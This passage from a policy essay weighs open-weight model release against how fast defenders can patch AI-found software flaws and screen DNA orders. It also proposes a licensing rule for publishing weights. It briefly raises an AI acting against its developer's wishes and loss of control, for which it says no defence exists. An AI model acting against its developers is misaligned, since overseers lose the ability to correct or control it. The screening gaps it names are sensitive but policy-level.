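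Defence is limited by how quickly people can review and fix vulnerabilities. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but reviewed only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had already asked it to send reports more slowly. Even if all 629 fixes have come since April, maintainers have released only about 90 a month, and at that rate the other 4,458 reports would take them about four years. Some of those reports will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms that need no fix, but maintainers will still have to spend time checking them.

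Companies that own the code they scan have done much better. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. The public ledger also omits whatever Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, so it understates what the project achieved.

### Patching time and the open-weight lag

A fix protects nobody until users install it. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for other flaws. The credit-rating firm Moody's based these figures on data from February 2026, so they may have changed since. For a flaw that Mythos Preview finds and nobody has yet exploited, the time adds up as follows:

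- writing the fix: about 14 days, Anthropic's average for serious flaws
- installing it on half of the affected systems: about 107 days
- total: 121 days, or four months

Open-weight models have recently lagged the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, so if a maintainer fixes a flaw promptly, about half of the affected systems will be safe after four months. The rest will still be exposed, as will every system with a flaw that is waiting for review. The 14-day average also makes the process look faster than it is, because it presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have fixed. When Anthropic published the average, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

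Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3's hacking ability came only five months after Glasswing began, when most of the reported open-source flaws still had no fix.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Most attacks on newly disclosed flaws begin long before the median organisation has installed the patch, according to Pogorelec (2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). So far, though, VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws in the public catalogue that it has identified as found by Anthropic.

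The buffer was therefore long enough for browser makers and large companies, which can fix their own code and send out updates quickly, but too short for many volunteers and for organisations that install updates late. These organisations need protection that does not depend on a single patch, such as multifactor login, safer default settings and logs for detecting intruders. Kapoor and Narayanan want public support for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, which cannot afford the testing that Glasswing's partners can.

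### Screening orders for DNA

A person who wants to make a dangerous virus needs knowledge, biological material and laboratory skill. A private copy of a model can supply some of the knowledge, and no authority can stop it from answering. But the person still has to get the material from somewhere.

Suppose someone has a 10% chance of managing each of the three. The chance of managing all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If a model raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 100%, the overall chance rises tenfold to 1%. A control that cut the chance of getting the material from 10% to 1% would bring the overall chance back to 0.1%, wherever the advice came from. Practical skill also remains a serious obstacle, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested.

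Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that build it to a written sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, which showed that someone could misuse this technology, and that private companies began to develop screening software a few years later. A screening company compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order.

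In the United States, screening was voluntary until a 2024 framework made it a condition of federal research funding. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued one on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
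- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend the duty to the whole American market. H.R. 10197 went to a House committee after its introduction in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined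 leaders of American DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Wang Fang (2026) reports biologists' criticisms of the policy in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that orders below the length limit escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. The policy also applies only in the United States, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

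Screening can deter people even before every supplier takes part. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a supplier picked at random would catch it 72% of the time. A buyer who tried three suppliers would have a 98% chance of alerting at least one. Deterrence works only if suppliers report suspicious orders and buyers cannot tell who screens, which is why Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers uncertain.

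Screening takes much longer to introduce than patching. It will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the presidential order of May 2025. That delay is several times the usual lag of open-weight models, and even then screening will cover only part of one country's market.

### Harms without a ready defence

Screening works best against sequences that scientists already know to be dangerous. If a future model could design a new pathogen, the pathogen's sequence might match nothing on any list, and work on a vaccine would start only after people fell ill. Stockpiled masks, disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses would reduce deaths without preventing the outbreak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the American system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.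 In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) therefore plan for detection, tracing the source, response and recovery as well as prevention.

Some industrial equipment is also hard to defend because its owners can't update it without shutting down a plant, and replacing it takes years. Toner accepts that power companies and similar operators may not manage to change their security in time.

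An AI system that acts against its developer's wishes is even harder to defend against. Toner excludes this case from the argument for adaptation because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues are more willing to apply their framework to a loss of control over AI decision-makers, but there is no established defence against this comparable to a software patch.

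These differences suggest a rule for publishing weights. A licensing authority would ask which serious harms the model makes much easier, allowing for later fine-tuning and extra computation, and how long defenders need to prepare for each. Holding the weights back protects people only until another developer publishes an equivalent model, so:

- useful delay = the shorter of the time defenders need and the time until an equivalent model is public

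For hacking, delaying publication by several months would let many organisations install their patches. For known pathogens, the authority would have reason to wait until screening covered private buyers too. For a harm with no known defence, defenders can't say when they will be ready, so the authority should refuse publication as soon as testers find that the model gives substantial help in causing it. The decision would therefore depend on the least defended harm, however safe the model was in other respects. A developer could still publish a version trained on filtered data, if the filtering had kept out the dangerous ability.

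Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. This rule sets an end point when a defence is on the way, but not when nobody has found one. Even in that case, withholding weights would only give researchers time to find a defence, because the capability would keep getting cheaper to train.
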